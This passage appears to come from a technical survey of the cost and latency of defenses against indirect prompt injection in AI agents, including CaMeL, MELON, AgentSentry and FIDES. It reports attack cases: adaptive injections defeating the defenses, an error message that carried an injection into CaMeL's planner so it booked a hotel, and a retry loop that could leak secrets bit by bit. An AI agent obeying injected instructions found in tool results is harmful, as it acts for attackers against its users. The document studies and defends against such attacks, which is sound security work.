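The Sanitizer's prompt has the model give its verdict before it writes the sanitized text, so a program could stop the call as soon as the verdict is "safe" and pass the original text to the agent. The model would then write only an explanation and a one-word verdict for clean results, which make up most tool results. However, if the model wrongly judged a result safe, any injection in it would reach the agent unchanged.

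Writing less text can also weaken the defense. Bhagwatkar and colleagues attacked the Sanitizer and PromptArmor on AgentDojo's Slack tasks, trying a more elaborate injection each time a simpler one failed. The attacks eventually succeeded in 30% of cases against the Sanitizer and 75.5% against PromptArmor. The researchers attribute the gap to the Sanitizer rewriting the whole result, while PromptArmor has to recognize the injected passage before it can remove it.

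The rewriting model can differ from the agent's. When the researchers kept GPT-4o as the agent and used Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, as the Sanitizer, attacks still succeeded in less than 1% of AgentDojo runs and the agent completed about as many benign tasks. An operator can therefore choose a rewriting model for speed and price, at least when defending against the benchmark's standard attacks.

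### Output tokens and energy

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 11 defenses on six small open models in *When LLM Defenses Backfire* and found evidence that output drives both latency and energy use. The defenses target jailbreaks, not injected tool results, but the relationship between tokens and hardware time should be the same.

In the results for Llama-3.1-8B, time and energy followed output length much more closely than input length. Without a defense, the average query had 67 input tokens and 504 output tokens, took 12.5 seconds and used about 3,000 joules. PriorityGoal, which adds a long block of safety instructions to the prompt, raised the input to 811 tokens. Output was still about 490 tokens, the time was 12.4 seconds, and energy use rose by only 3%. SmoothLLM, which sends several altered copies of the prompt to the model, multiplied output tokens, time and energy by 6.0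 each.

That is about 6 joules per output token for Llama-3.1-8B, with and without SmoothLLM. Across the six models, it ranges from about 4 to 12 joules. At 6 joules, the 3,200 tokens of full rewriting in the example task would use about 19,000 joules, or 5 watt-hours, compared with 3,000 joules for the agent's own 500 tokens. Zhang and colleagues caution that absolute numbers depend on the hardware and on how many requests the server processes together, and a frontier model would use a different amount. The ratio of about 6 to 1 between rewriting and the agent's own output is more reliable.

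The average inputs in these tests were at most 900 tokens long. Reading tens of thousands of tokens takes noticeable time and energy, so the finding that input adds almost no time or energy doesn't apply to a long agent history without caching.

One of the 11 defenses, Self-Paraphrase, rewords the user's prompt before the model answers it. On Llama-3.1-8B it added only 64 output tokens and about 13% to the time because the prompts were short. Paraphrasing an 800-token tool result would add more than ten times as many output tokens.

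Wang and colleagues report surprisingly low overhead for paraphrasing. On AgentPI, the agent with paraphrasing took 0.97 times as long as the undefended agent and used 1.01 times the input tokens and 1.08 times the output tokens. The extra output is about 37 tokens per task, which is enough to reword a user's request of a sentence or two but far too few to reword the tool results in a task that reads 4,500 input tokens. The paraphrased text was therefore probably the request. If so, the untrusted text was left unchanged, and these figures don't measure the overhead of rewriting it.

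Paraphrasing can also lose important details. Zhang and colleagues found that Self-Paraphrase lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on a test of following precise instructions from 75% to 18%. A paraphrased tool result could similarly omit an account number or file name, forcing the agent to call the tool again.

### Shortening text without a model call

A defense can avoid generating output tokens by selecting parts of the original text instead of rewriting it. MINE, from Qualcomm's research group, does this with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. It keeps the passages that best match the user's request, on the assumption that an injection will usually be about something else. It doesn't look for attacks.

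MINE first splits the text at sentence boundaries and merges short sentences until each span has at least 50 characters. A small model computes an embedding for the request and for every span. MINE then looks for the set of spans C that maximizes

MI(q, C) − α · Var(C)

where q is the request. The first term estimates the mutual information between the request and the selected spans, meaning how much one reveals about the other. It equals −½ log(1 − s²), where s is the similarity between the request's embedding and the average embedding of the spans, so it rises as the spans get closer to the request. The second term measures how far the spans are from each other in meaning, which penalizes a stray passage on an unrelated subject. The setting α, 0.4 in the experiments, controls the size of the penalty.

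MINE starts by giving every span an equal weight, then adjusts all the weights together over 20 rounds. It keeps the 5 spans with the highest weights for a short text and the top 40 for a long one. This avoids testing every possible set of spans, which would take 2ⁿ evaluations for n spans. The arithmetic takes little time compared with a call to a large model.

In *MINE*, Phan, Pham and Nguyen (2026) timed the method on questions about documents, using Llama-3.1-70B on four Nvidia H100 GPUs. The timings cover both the defense and the model's answer, but include no undefended run, so the closest baseline is the sandwich defense, which adds only a few tokens. On short documents without an injection, MINE took 0.52 seconds and the sandwich defense 0.39. On documents averaging about 4,000 words, MINE took 0.78 seconds and the sandwich defense 1.13, because shortening the prompt saved MINE more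 time than selecting the text took. A third defense, which uses a trained model to detect and remove injections, took 0.93 seconds on the short documents and 2.06 on the long ones.

Injections widened the latency gap. When an attack disguised the injection as a natural turn in a conversation, the sandwich defense took 1.28 seconds on short documents and 3.66 on long ones, because the model often obeyed the attacker and wrote long responses. MINE's times hardly changed.

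A filter of this kind could save more for an agent than for a question-answering system, because an agent rereads earlier results at each step, while a question-answering system reads each document only once. If the filter cut each result in the example task from 800 tokens to 200, input would fall from 19,000 tokens to 13,000 and the price from $0.086 to $0.062, which is less than the undefended agent costs. But the filter could also remove text that the agent needs at a later step, and a request such as "deal with my unread email" gives the filter little to match text against.

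Phan and colleagues acknowledge that MINE's method of splitting text assumes ordinary prose, and that code, tables and JSON, a common format for tool results, can produce spans too coarse to separate an injection from the legitimate content around it. On InjecAgent, a benchmark of attacks through tool results, 98.8% of the Llama-3.1-70B agent's responses were well formed without a defense and 90.2% with MINE. With Qwen3-30B, the difference was only 0.2 percentage points. An agent would typically have to repeat a malformed step, which adds a full model call.

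Injections that stay on topic are harder to filter out. When Phan and colleagues wrote injections with full knowledge of the method and matched them to the document's subject, 23% succeeded on long documents. The model answered 65% of the questions correctly, down from 89% under ordinary attacks.

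## Checking each action with another model call

An injection that gets past scanning and rewriting does most of its damage through a tool call, such as sending an email to the attacker. A program can therefore check each tool call before running it, while still letting the agent read untrusted text. In an alignment check, a model judges whether the call serves the user's request. In a replay check, the agent's own model runs the step again with part of the prompt masked or weakened, and the program compares the two proposed actions.

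### Alignment checks

Task Shield starts a run with a model call that turns the user's request into a list of tasks. It then makes two more model calls for each tool call, as Ji, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks* (IPI stands for indirect prompt injection, which arrives through tool results). One call extracts any instructions from the tool result, and the other judges whether the user's tasks require them. If the tasks don't require them, Task Shield intervenes before the agent can follow them.

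The example task has four tool calls, so Task Shield would add nine model calls to the agent's five. One lists the user's tasks, and it is the only one that can overlap with the agent's first step. The other eight are two for each tool call, one to extract instructions and one to judge them. The judging call needs the extracted instructions, so the two run in sequence and the agent waits for both.

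Each of these calls can be short, because extraction needs only the tool result and judging needs only the instructions and the task list. But *The Task Shield* (2024) reports that the cost of model calls limited its experiments to one benchmark and one family of models. Ji and colleagues also measured far more tokens than short calls would use.

Ji and colleagues also found that Task Shield raises many false alarms on benign tasks. The agent still completed 84% of these tasks, compared with 80% without a defense, because Task Shield responds to an alarm by prompting the agent to revise its action instead of stopping the run. Each revision adds an agent step, in which the model processes the whole history again.

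LlamaFirewall's alignment check reads the agent's written reasoning as well as its actions. *LlamaFirewall* argues that this makes hijacking easier to detect because agents often state their motives, for example that they are transferring money because a website told them to. The checker's prompt contains worked examples, and the checker writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Ji and colleagues measured the check's overhead on AgentDojo's benign tasks with GPT-4o.

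| Task suite | Tokens without check | Tokens with check | Multiplier | Time without check | Time with check | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 9,534 | 16,632 | 1.7 | 5.0 s | 8.9 s | 1.8 |
| Travel | 12,900 | 26,353 | 2.0 | 8.1 s | 23.6 s | 2.9 |
| Banking | 3,216 | 6,829 | 2.1 | 2.7 s | 7.5 s | 2.8 |
| Slack | 4,149 | 13,948 | 3.4 | 3.7 s | 19.4 s | 5.2 |
| All | 8,020 | 16,438 | 2.0 | 5.0 s | 14.0 s | 2.8 |

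Time rose more than token use in every suite, probably because the checker writes out its reasoning. The multipliers for Slack are about two to three times those for Workspace, so an operator can't predict the overhead on its own tasks from the average alone.

In the example task, suppose the checker's instructions, worked examples and the user's request take 1,000 tokens. If the checker also reads the proposed call and all earlier actions and tool results, its four checks take 9,800 input tokens in total. If it writes 200 tokens each time, the checks cost about $0.055 at Claude Opus 5.5's prices, which raises the price of the task to 1.6 times the $0.086 it costs without defenses. The checks also add 16 seconds to the 10 seconds the agent spends writing. Each check has to wait until the agent has proposed a call, so none of that time can overlap with the agent's own step. An operator can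 save 4 seconds by skipping the check on the first step, when the agent has not yet read any untrusted text.

The checker can be a different model from the agent's. At GPT-5.6 Luna's reduced price, the same four checks would add about 3% to the price of the task. As with rewriting, a cheaper model may not shorten the wait, and *The Task Shield* warns that its checks may become less accurate with weaker models.

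### Why a replay costs about as much as the step

A replay check has to change only one part of the prompt. If the program also dropped the tool descriptions or earlier actions to save tokens, the agent might choose a different action for that reason, and the comparison wouldn't show whether the untrusted text had affected the choice. The replay therefore reads nearly as many tokens as the original step. It also has to run on the agent's own model, because a cheaper model might choose a different action even with an identical prompt.

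In the example task, the first step comes before any untrusted text and the last ends in an answer instead of a tool call, so there are three steps to replay.

| Replayed step | Input tokens | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,900 | 100 |
| 3 | 3,800 | 100 |
| 4 | 4,700 | 100 |
| Total | 11,400 | 300 |

The replays cost about $0.052, which raises the price of the task from $0.086 to $0.138, a factor of 1.6. The factor is the same if the model also writes 500 tokens of reasoning at every step and keeps them in its history, because the reasoning raises the cost of the steps and the replays in the same proportion.

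The multiplier rises with the length of the run, because the two steps that need no replay become a smaller share of the work. If all steps are the same size, it is 1.8 for ten steps and nearly 2.0 for a hundred. With rewriting, the multiplier falls as runs get longer.

Prompt caching still works for replays that change only the tool results, because each replay starts with the same 2,000-token prompt as the agent's own calls and extends the previous replay. If the provider caches everything it can, the run costs about $0.062, or 1.5 times the $0.041 it costs without the defense.

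If the program starts each replay only after the agent has proposed a call, the three replays add 6 seconds of writing time. A replay doesn't need the agent's proposal as input, so the program can instead run each step and its replay at the same time and wait only for the slower one. But it can't know in advance whether a step will end in a tool call, so it would also replay the final step, which is the longest, and the multiplier would rise from 1.6 to 1.9.

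### Masking the user's request

*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) checks for injections by running the agent's model again without the user's request. It relies on the observation that a hijacked agent's next action depends mostly on the injected text and very little on what the user wanted. After each tool result, MELON sends the model a second prompt that joins all the tool results into one block, leaves out the agent's earlier actions and replaces the user's request with a neutral one that normally requires no tools. If the model calls a tool anyway, an instruction in the tool results probably caused it.

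MELON stores every tool call from these masked runs. It compares the embedding of each call the agent proposes with those of all the stored calls, and raises an alarm if any pair is similar enough. It keeps earlier calls because a model without the user's task may follow the injection several steps before the real agent does. A tool call in a masked run does not trigger an alarm by itself, because many injections that work on the masked run fail to divert the agent. Stopping the agent then would interrupt a harmless run.

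MELON adds one model call to every step that follows a tool result, plus embedding comparisons that take little compute. If the neutral request is as long as the user's, the four masked prompts in the example task would total about 16,000 input tokens, compared with 17,000 for the agent's own prompts in those four steps. The two worked examples that MELON includes in each masked prompt would increase that total. If every masked run writes 100 tokens, the task costs at least 1.8 times as much as it would without the defense. The masked run and the agent's step can run in parallel, but the tool has to wait for both. Published token counts for MELON differ widely between studies.

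### Weakening the untrusted text

AttriGuard keeps the user's request and weakens the tool results. A helper model first turns structured data such as JSON into plain sentences, because agents write tool calls in similar formats and may copy the data. It then turns commands into third-person statements, so that "You should send the report" becomes "The text states that the report should be sent." An optional third operation weakens the reasons a text gives for an action. AttriGuard rewrites only the newest tool result at each step and reuses earlier rewrites.

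The agent's model then repeats the step with the weakened results and the original history of actions. AttriGuard keeps that history fixed because a second agent running freely would gradually make different harmless choices, such as calling the same tools in another order, and the defense would wrongly flag those differences as attacks.

AttriGuard uses ordinary code for most of the comparison. The code blocks the proposed call if the replay contains no call to the same tool, and allows it if the arguments match after minor formatting differences are removed. AttriGuard asks a helper model for a judgment only when the tool matches but the arguments don't. That model reads the user's task and the calls being compared, but not the rest of the history. He and colleagues found no consistent benefit from giving it more context, so the shorter prompt saves tokens with no apparent loss.

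Rewriting probably adds more delay than the replay. In the example task, AttriGuard would rewrite the first three tool results. If it rewrites each 800-token result in a single pass with 300 tokens of instructions, the three passes use 3,300 input tokens and 2,400 output tokens. At Opus 5.5's prices they cost about $0.061, more than the replays, and the whole task costs 2.3 times as much as it would without a defense. A small helper model would bring that back to about 1.6 times.

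At 50 tokens per second, each rewrite takes 16 seconds. It can start as soon as the tool result arrives and overlap with the agent's 2-second step, but the replay can't start until it finishes. The three checks would therefore add about 48 seconds to the run. A faster helper model would reduce this delay. In attacked runs, He and colleagues measured roughly three times the undefended latency.

AttriGuard uses the weakened text only for checking, because it can lose details that a tool call needs. An agent that acted directly on the weakened text would need no replay, but in a test by He et al. with GPT-4.1-mini, it completed 62% of benign tasks instead of 71%.

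The rewriting seems to make the check harder to defeat. When attackers knew the defense and could try up to 200 injections per task, they succeeded in 82% of cases against MELON and 7% against AttriGuard, both with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent. In that test, AttriGuard used the third rewriting operation, which its latency measurements don't include.

When AttriGuard blocks a legitimate action by mistake, it returns an empty result with a warning and lets the agent continue, which adds at least one more step. As with scans, wrong blocks are more likely in longer tasks. On AgentDojo's travel tasks, which can take up to 18 tool calls, the share of benign tasks that Llama 3.3 70B completed fell by roughly 20% with AttriGuard.

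### AgentSentry's four versions of a step

*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares up to four versions of each step that follows a tool result. The versions combine an intact or masked user request with an intact or cleaned tool result.

1. The agent's model proposes an action from the intact prompt.
2. The same model reads the tool result with a fixed set of instructions in place of the user's request. It reports whether the text tries to control the agent, quotes the passages that do, and gives the action they would cause.
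3. Ordinary code finds the quoted passages and removes them, which produces the cleaned tool result without another model call.
4. The model runs again on the cleaned result, once with the user's request and once with the masking instructions.

AgentSentry raises an alarm if the agent's proposed action and the action from the masked run both disappear when the agent reads the cleaned result. It also tracks these comparisons over three consecutive tool results to catch injections that take effect gradually, and checks whether a proposed action matches one from an earlier masked run. Both extra tests use stored results and need no model calls.

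After an alarm, the agent continues from the cleaned result instead of stopping. It can often use the action the model proposed in step 4, and needs another model call only if that action is unsuitable. This preserves the work already done on attacked runs that would otherwise end early. In a test of 560 attacked Workspace tasks, the agent completed 92% with AgentSentry and 55% with a version that stopped at every alarm.

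The agent has to make the first of the four calls anyway, so AgentSentry reuses its output. If the masked run finds nothing to remove, the cleaned result is identical to the original, so AgentSentry skips both runs in step 4 and reuses the earlier outputs. A clean tool result therefore requires one extra call, while a result with suspicious passages requires three, or four if the agent needs a new action.

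The masked run doesn't depend on the agent's proposal, so it could run while the agent generates it. The runs on the cleaned result have to wait for the quoted passages but could run in parallel with each other. All required comparisons have to finish before the tool runs. Replays don't execute tools, so they add no tool delays and can't send an email twice.

An operator could avoid the calls in step 4 by always deleting what the masked run flags. Zhang and colleagues tested that shortcut on 36 benign tasks, and it altered the tool results in 21 of them, compared with 6 for the full method. They ran each version only once, with the model set to give the same answer every time. A deployment that uses random sampling might need several runs of each version for a reliable comparison, which would multiply the replay calls.

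### AgentSentry on benign and attacked runs

Zhang and colleagues measured the overhead with Alibaba's Qwen3-Max on AgentDojo. The figures are averages per run and include both the agent's calls and the defense's.

| Measure | Benign, no defense | Benign, AgentSentry | Multiplier | Attacked, no defense | Attacked, AgentSentry | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end latency | 17.09 s | 37.95 s | 2.22 | 26.37 s | 50.10 s | 1.90 |
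| Model calls | 4.49 | 8.04 | 1.79 | 4.53 | 9.59 | 2.12 |
| Tokens | 4,654 | 11,698 | 2.51 | 13,797 | 27,480 | 1.99 |

Without the defense, a benign run averages 4.49 calls, about 3.49 of which follow a tool result. Adding one masked run for each of those would bring the total to 7.98, close to the measured 8.04. By the same rule, the example task takes nine calls instead of five. Attacked runs used about 1.5 calls more than this rule predicts, and the replays on cleaned results could plausibly account for the difference.

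AgentSentry added 20.9 seconds to the average benign run, or 5.9 seconds per extra call. An undefended step took 3.8 seconds, including the tool call, so the masked replays seem to have run one after another. Overlapping each replay with the agent's step might have cut the delay by up to 13 seconds.

Benign runs had larger multipliers for latency and tokens, although attacked runs had a larger multiplier for calls. Zhang and colleagues explain that an undefended agent in an attacked run spends part of its time on the attacker's task. AgentSentry cuts this work short, which offsets some of the latency and tokens that the replays add. A benign run has no such work to cut, but AgentSentry still has to check every tool result before it can conclude that nothing is wrong.

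That explanation probably accounts for only part of the difference, because the undefended agent made nearly the same number of calls in attacked and benign runs. Its calls were much longer in attacked runs, averaging about 3,000 tokens, compared with 1,000 in benign runs. The masking instructions add a fixed number of tokens to every replay, so they lengthen short prompts by a larger percentage. Each added call used about 2,000 tokens in benign runs, nearly twice as many as an undefended call, and 2,700 in attacked runs, slightly fewer than an undefended call.

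The two groups also contain different tasks. The benign runs cover all four of AgentDojo's task suites, while the attacked runs cover only Workspace with one type of attack. AgentSentry added more to attacked runs (13,700 tokens and 23.7 seconds) than to benign runs (7,000 tokens and 20.9 seconds). The benign multipliers are still higher because the benign runs were shorter without the defense.

On the attacked tasks, AttriGuard took 53.17 seconds and 7.91 calls, slightly slower than AgentSentry despite making fewer calls. Each of its extra calls took about 8 seconds, compared with 5 for AgentSentry, which may be because AttriGuard rewrites whole tool results. Two defenses that analyze records of the agent's actions, AgentArmor and TraceAegis, took 55.94 and 83.80 seconds.

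The benign figures matter most to an operator because nearly all real traffic is benign. If one run in a thousand contained an injection, AgentSentry's average token multiplier would still be 2.51. An operator who planned with the multiplier for attacked runs, 1.99, would expect about 9,300 tokens per benign run but use 11,700, so the token budget would be 21% too low.

AgentSentry's overhead is larger per completed task than per attempted task, because Qwen3-Max completed 86% of the benign tasks without a defense and 80% with AgentSentry. Per completed benign task, the agent used 2.7 times as many tokens and took 2.4 times as long with AgentSentry.

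## Quarantined models and plans run by an interpreter

Rewriting and replay checks must run again after every tool result, because one model both reads untrusted text and chooses the agent's actions. In 2023, the programmer Simon Willison proposed a dual-model design that separates these jobs. A planner that sees only trusted text chooses the tool calls, and a quarantined model reads the tool results and returns only values, such as a date or an amount. An injection can still make the quarantined model return a wrong value, but it can't add an action to the plan.

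CaMeL (short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning"), a 2025 system, goes further by having its planner write the whole plan as a program before the agent reads any untrusted text.

### How CaMeL runs a task

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the invoice that Anna emailed. The planner reads the request, the tool descriptions and instructions for writing in a restricted subset of Python. It then writes a program along these lines:

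```
email   = find_email(sender="Anna", subject="invoice")
amount  = ask_quarantined("What is the total?", email, float)
account = ask_quarantined("Which account should receive it?", email, str)
send_money(account, amount)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. At the second line it sends the email and the question to the quarantined model, which must answer with a number. The third line returns text, which could contain an injection, but the planner never reads it. The interpreter stores both answers in variables and passes them to the payment tool.

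The interpreter also tracks where each value came from. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, lay out the labeling scheme that CaMeL and similar systems use. In its simplest form, a value is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and anything computed from an untrusted value is also untrusted. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels with a rule for that tool. A call with arguments a_1 … a_n passes if

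ℓ ⊑ π_f and ℓ_i ⊑ π_i for every argument i

where ℓ is the label of the context that chose the call, ℓ_i is the label of argument a_i, and the π's are the least trusted labels that the rule accepts. The symbol ⊑ orders the labels, with T ⊑ U, so a rule that accepts U also accepts T.

A second kind of label lists the people who may read a value. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. A rule for an email tool can require every recipient to be on the list. The interpreter makes all these comparisons without a model call.

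In the invoice example, the account number came from an email, so it is untrusted. If the rule for payments requires a trusted recipient, the interpreter blocks the call or asks the user to approve it.

A program can also fail because of a bug, such as an attempt to read a field that doesn't exist. CaMeL then sends the planner an error message and the planner writes a corrected program, so each retry adds a planner call.

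### The example task

CaMeL's planner needs a longer prompt than an ordinary agent because the prompt has to explain the programming language and the quarantined model as well as the tools. This estimate assumes a 5,000-token prompt, compared with 2,000 for the undefended agent in the example task, and a 400-token program. Each of the four tool results goes to the quarantined model once, in a call that reads 1,100 tokens (the 800-token result and 300 tokens of instructions) and writes 50. The estimate also assumes that the program assembles the final answer from the extracted values without another model call.

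The run then takes 5,000 + 4 × 1,100 = 9,400 input tokens, about half of the undefended agent's 19,000, because no model call resends the growing history. The planner reads its prompt once, the interpreter keeps intermediate results in memory, and the quarantined model reads each result once instead of up to four times.

Retries can cancel the saving. If each retry adds the failed program and a 200-token error message to the planner's prompt, the planner reads 5,600 tokens on the first retry and 6,200 on the second. With both retries, the run takes 21,200 input tokens, more than the undefended agent. The table uses Claude Opus 5.5's prices and again 50 tokens per second.

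| Run | Input tokens | Output tokens | Price | Writing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended agent | 19,000 | 500 | $0.086 | 10 s |
| CaMeL, no retry | 9,400 | 600 | $0.050 | 12 s |
| CaMeL, one retry | 15,000 | 1,000 | $0.080 | 20 s |
| CaMeL, two retries | 21,200 | 1,400 | $0.113 | 28 s |
| CaMeL, two retries that repeat all extractions | 30,000 | 1,800 | $0.156 | 36 s |

These numbers are calculated from the assumptions, not measured. Under those assumptions, one retry uses up nearly all of the price advantage and brings writing time to twice the undefended figure, because the planner writes the whole program again. The last row covers programs that fail near the end, where a new attempt may have to repeat extractions that already succeeded and could also repeat actions.

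Measurements of CaMeL's token use vary at least as much. Ji and colleagues found that it used about 0.6 times the undefended amount, while He and colleagues found that it used more than ten times the undefended amount in attacked runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The saving grows with the length of the task. If S is the planner's prompt, r is the length of a tool result and i is the length of the quarantined model's instructions, a task of n steps without retries takes

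input tokens = S + (n − 1)(r + i)

CaMeL's input grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the undefended agent's grows with the square of that number. With the figures above, CaMeL uses more input on a two-step task (6,100 tokens compared with 4,900) and less from three steps on. At ten steps, it uses 14,900 tokens compared with 60,500. But a longer task needs a longer program and gives the planner more chances to make a mistake.

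Prompt caching removes much of the advantage, since it lowers the cost of the undefended run to about $0.041. CaMeL's single planner call can't reuse an earlier call from the same run, so a run without retries still costs $0.050, or 1.2 times as much. Two retries that reuse the cached prompt raise that to about $0.079, or 1.9 times as much. An operator with steady traffic can reduce these costs, because most of the planner's prompt is the same for every user. If both agents' starting prompts are already cached, each run costs about $0.031.

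### How much code the planner writes

The assumed 400 tokens of code are close to what CaMeL writes on AgentDojo. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL's plans for the benchmark average 52 lines, 4.9 tool calls and 3.7 conditional branches. At about eight tokens per line, 52 lines is a little over 400 tokens.

The researchers also adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Because the planner never sees the screen, it has to prepare for everything that might appear, such as a cookie banner or a browser that is already open. The plans average 213 lines, 41 tool calls and 40 branches. At the same eight tokens per line, the planner would write about 1,700 tokens, which takes 34 seconds at 50 tokens per second. About half of the plan consists of fallback paths that don't execute on a given run,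 but the operator still pays for the tokens used to write them.

The interpreter also needs more model calls to choose among those branches. A quarantined model first describes the screen, and another quarantined call checks the description against a condition the planner wrote in advance. An undefended agent would do both in the step that chooses its next click. The adapted system kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models on the benchmark OSWorld. It did better with several independent planning attempts, each of which adds another long program.

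### Why retries are hard to make cheap and safe

A detailed error message helps the planner fix its program, but it can also contain untrusted text. Ji and colleagues describe a run in which CaMeL had to book a restaurant based on its rating. The planner's program tried to convert text containing the rating, "4.6", to a number without using the quarantined model. The text also contained a review with an injection, so the conversion failed and the error message included the whole review. The planner read the message, followed the injection and wrote a hotel booking into its next program.

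CaMeL removes some content from error messages to limit this risk. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, point out that this gives no formal guarantee. The retry loop runs outside the interpreter that tracks labels, so each attempt starts as trusted even though it depends on earlier errors. Even an error with no text reveals whether the previous attempt failed, so an attacker who can cause many retries could extract a secret one bit at a time. A low limit on retries restricts this leak and caps the tokens and time they use, but more tasks will then end without an answer. Removing more of the message probably adds overhead too, since a planner with less information may need more attempts.

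Garby and colleagues built an agent, Randori, that moves the retries to a practice phase. The planner tests its program against artificial data and rewrites it until it works. The interpreter runs it on the user's real accounts only after that. The retries still use planner tokens, but error messages from the practice phase contain no text from an attacker, and retrying there can't send a payment twice. The practice phase misses some problems, such as violations of the labeling rules, which appear only in the real run.

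### Tasks that the rules block

Rule checks take almost no time to run, but they can stop legitimate work, which raises the number of tokens used per completed task. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each. With GPT-5.2, it completed 67% of the runs without its rules and 37.5% with them. With MiMo-v2.5, a model from Xiaomi, the share fell from 71% to 37.5%. Even if the rules added no tokens to a run, each completed task would take 1.8 to 1.9 times as many tokens as without them.

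Many of the blocked tasks resemble the invoice example, in which the user wants the agent to act on something in an untrusted file. Randori's planner can mark such a value as trusted when it writes the program, before it sees any outside text. With this option and all rules on, Randori completed 75% of the benign runs with GPT-5.2. The option also adds a risk, since in two of 1,296 attacked runs the agent read a file that an attacker had replaced with a false payment request, and paid it.

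Separating the two models stops many attacks even without the rules. In 97 of the 144 combinations of banking task and attack, the attacker needed a tool call that would never appear in a program written for the user's request. An operator who runs CaMeL without rules therefore keeps much of the protection and avoids most of the task losses. The rules matter most in the remaining 47 combinations, where the planned tools could also serve the attacker.

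An agent can also ask the user to approve a blocked call instead of giving up. This saves the work already done, but the wait adds to end-to-end latency. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email listing ten tasks, each of which needs a sensitive tool. Asking about each tool call interrupts the user ten times, while asking the user to vouch for the whole email interrupts them once. If the user takes 10 seconds to respond each time, asking once saves 90 seconds, far longer than the model calls take in the example task.

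### Fewer calls for the same plan

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) argues that the dual-model design "effectively doubles the number of model invocations" and estimates that a quarantined model could take more than 10 seconds to go through ten emails, at 1 to 2 seconds per call. But the number of calls doesn't have to double. In the example task, CaMeL makes one planner call and four quarantined calls, and the undefended agent also makes five. The 10-second estimate also assumes that the calls run in sequence, but an interpreter could send the emails to the quarantined model in parallel.

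Tallam and Miller suggest three ways to make fewer calls:

- Reuse a plan that has already worked for a common request, such as "summarize my inbox", so that the planner doesn't have to run again.
- Use ordinary code to read structured results such as JSON.
- Put many similar extractions into one call, such as the amounts on 100 receipts.

They report that reused plans and ordinary parsers together cut tokens and latency by up to 50% in internal tests, which they don't describe.

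If all four results in the example task were structured, so that the program could read them with ordinary code, only the planner call would remain. The task would use 5,000 input tokens and 400 output tokens, cost $0.028, and spend 8 seconds generating output, less than the undefended agent on every measure. The risk is that a result may not have the format the planner expected, as in the restaurant example, where the planner used ordinary code on text that turned out not to be a plain number.

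Batching calls to the quarantined model reduces instruction tokens and waiting time. Ten separate calls with 300 tokens of instructions each use 3,000 instruction tokens, while a single batched call uses 300. But if a batch includes emails from different senders, an injection in one email could change the values extracted from the others. Batching several questions about the same email avoids this problem. In the invoice example, one call could return both the amount and the account number, so the quarantined model would process the email once instead of twice.

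The quarantined model can also be cheaper than the planner. In the example task, the four extractions cost about $0.022 at Opus 5.5's prices and about $0.001 at GPT-5.6 Luna's. A weaker model may extract more wrong values, and the planner would not catch them because they never enter its context.

### FIDES: hiding results behind variables

FIDES, a system from Microsoft, keeps the labels and the quarantined model but does not write a program in advance. Its planner chooses one action per step, as an ordinary agent does. When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores it in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool or to the quarantined model without reading the text.

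According to *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), FIDES hides a result only if adding it to the planner's history would make the history less trusted or more confidential. The planner reads all other results directly and can adjust its plan to them. It can also inspect a hidden result, but reading the full text makes its history untrusted, and the rules then restrict its later tool calls. FIDES can also force what an inspection returns into a fixed format (constrained decoding), which leaves an attacker much less room to pass on an instruction.

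Each step still resends the planner's history, but the history is shorter because a variable name replaces each hidden result. If a name takes 20 tokens and the planner only passes values from tool to tool, the example task takes 11,200 input tokens and costs about $0.055, or 0.6 times the cost without the defense.

FIDES costs more when the agent needs something from inside the hidden text, because each question to the quarantined model is a tool call that takes a planner step as well as the quarantined call. In CaMeL, the same question is one line of the program. If the planner sends one question about each of the four results, a FIDES run has nine planner steps instead of five. It uses about 26,700 input tokens and 1,100 output tokens, takes 22 seconds to generate its output, and costs $0.129, or 1.5 times the undefended price. But a mistake in a FIDES step takes one more step to fix,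 while a mistake in CaMeL's program requires a new program.

Kolluri and colleagues built Prudentia on top of FIDES so that the agent asks for approval less often. Its planner knows the rules and labels and has to justify opening a variable before doing so. On AgentDojo, Prudentia needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than FIDES. The justification adds output tokens, but it can avoid a wait for the user's approval.

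### Fixing the tools but not the program

*IPIGuard* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has the planner choose tools in advance without writing a program. The planner produces a graph in which each node is a tool call and each arrow means that one call needs the result of another. It fills in the arguments it knows and marks the rest as unknown. The agent then works through the graph in order. It makes one model call to fill in a node's unknown arguments, and another after a tool result to decide whether it needs more information. At that point it can add tools that only read data, but not tools that change anything.

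If the planner knows only the first tool call's arguments in the example task, IPIGuard would make nine model calls instead of five: one to plan, three to fill in arguments, four to consider extra reading and one to write the answer. In attacked runs with GPT-4o-mini, An and colleagues found that input rose from 6,165 to 14,605 tokens (2.4 times), output from 179 to 560 tokens (3.1 times) and time from 7.1 to 13.9 seconds (1.9 times). He and colleagues measured a ninefold increase in latency with Gemini 2.5 Flash, also in attacked runs.

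The extra calls help the agent finish its work. In An and colleagues' tests, the agent completed 67% of benign tasks with IPIGuard and 68% without it. The share completed with IPIGuard fell to 53% when they removed both the added reading tools and a measure that answers injected instructions with a fake tool result. The agent's model still reads untrusted text when it fills in tool arguments, so IPIGuard limits which tools an injection can use but protects their arguments less strictly than CaMeL does.

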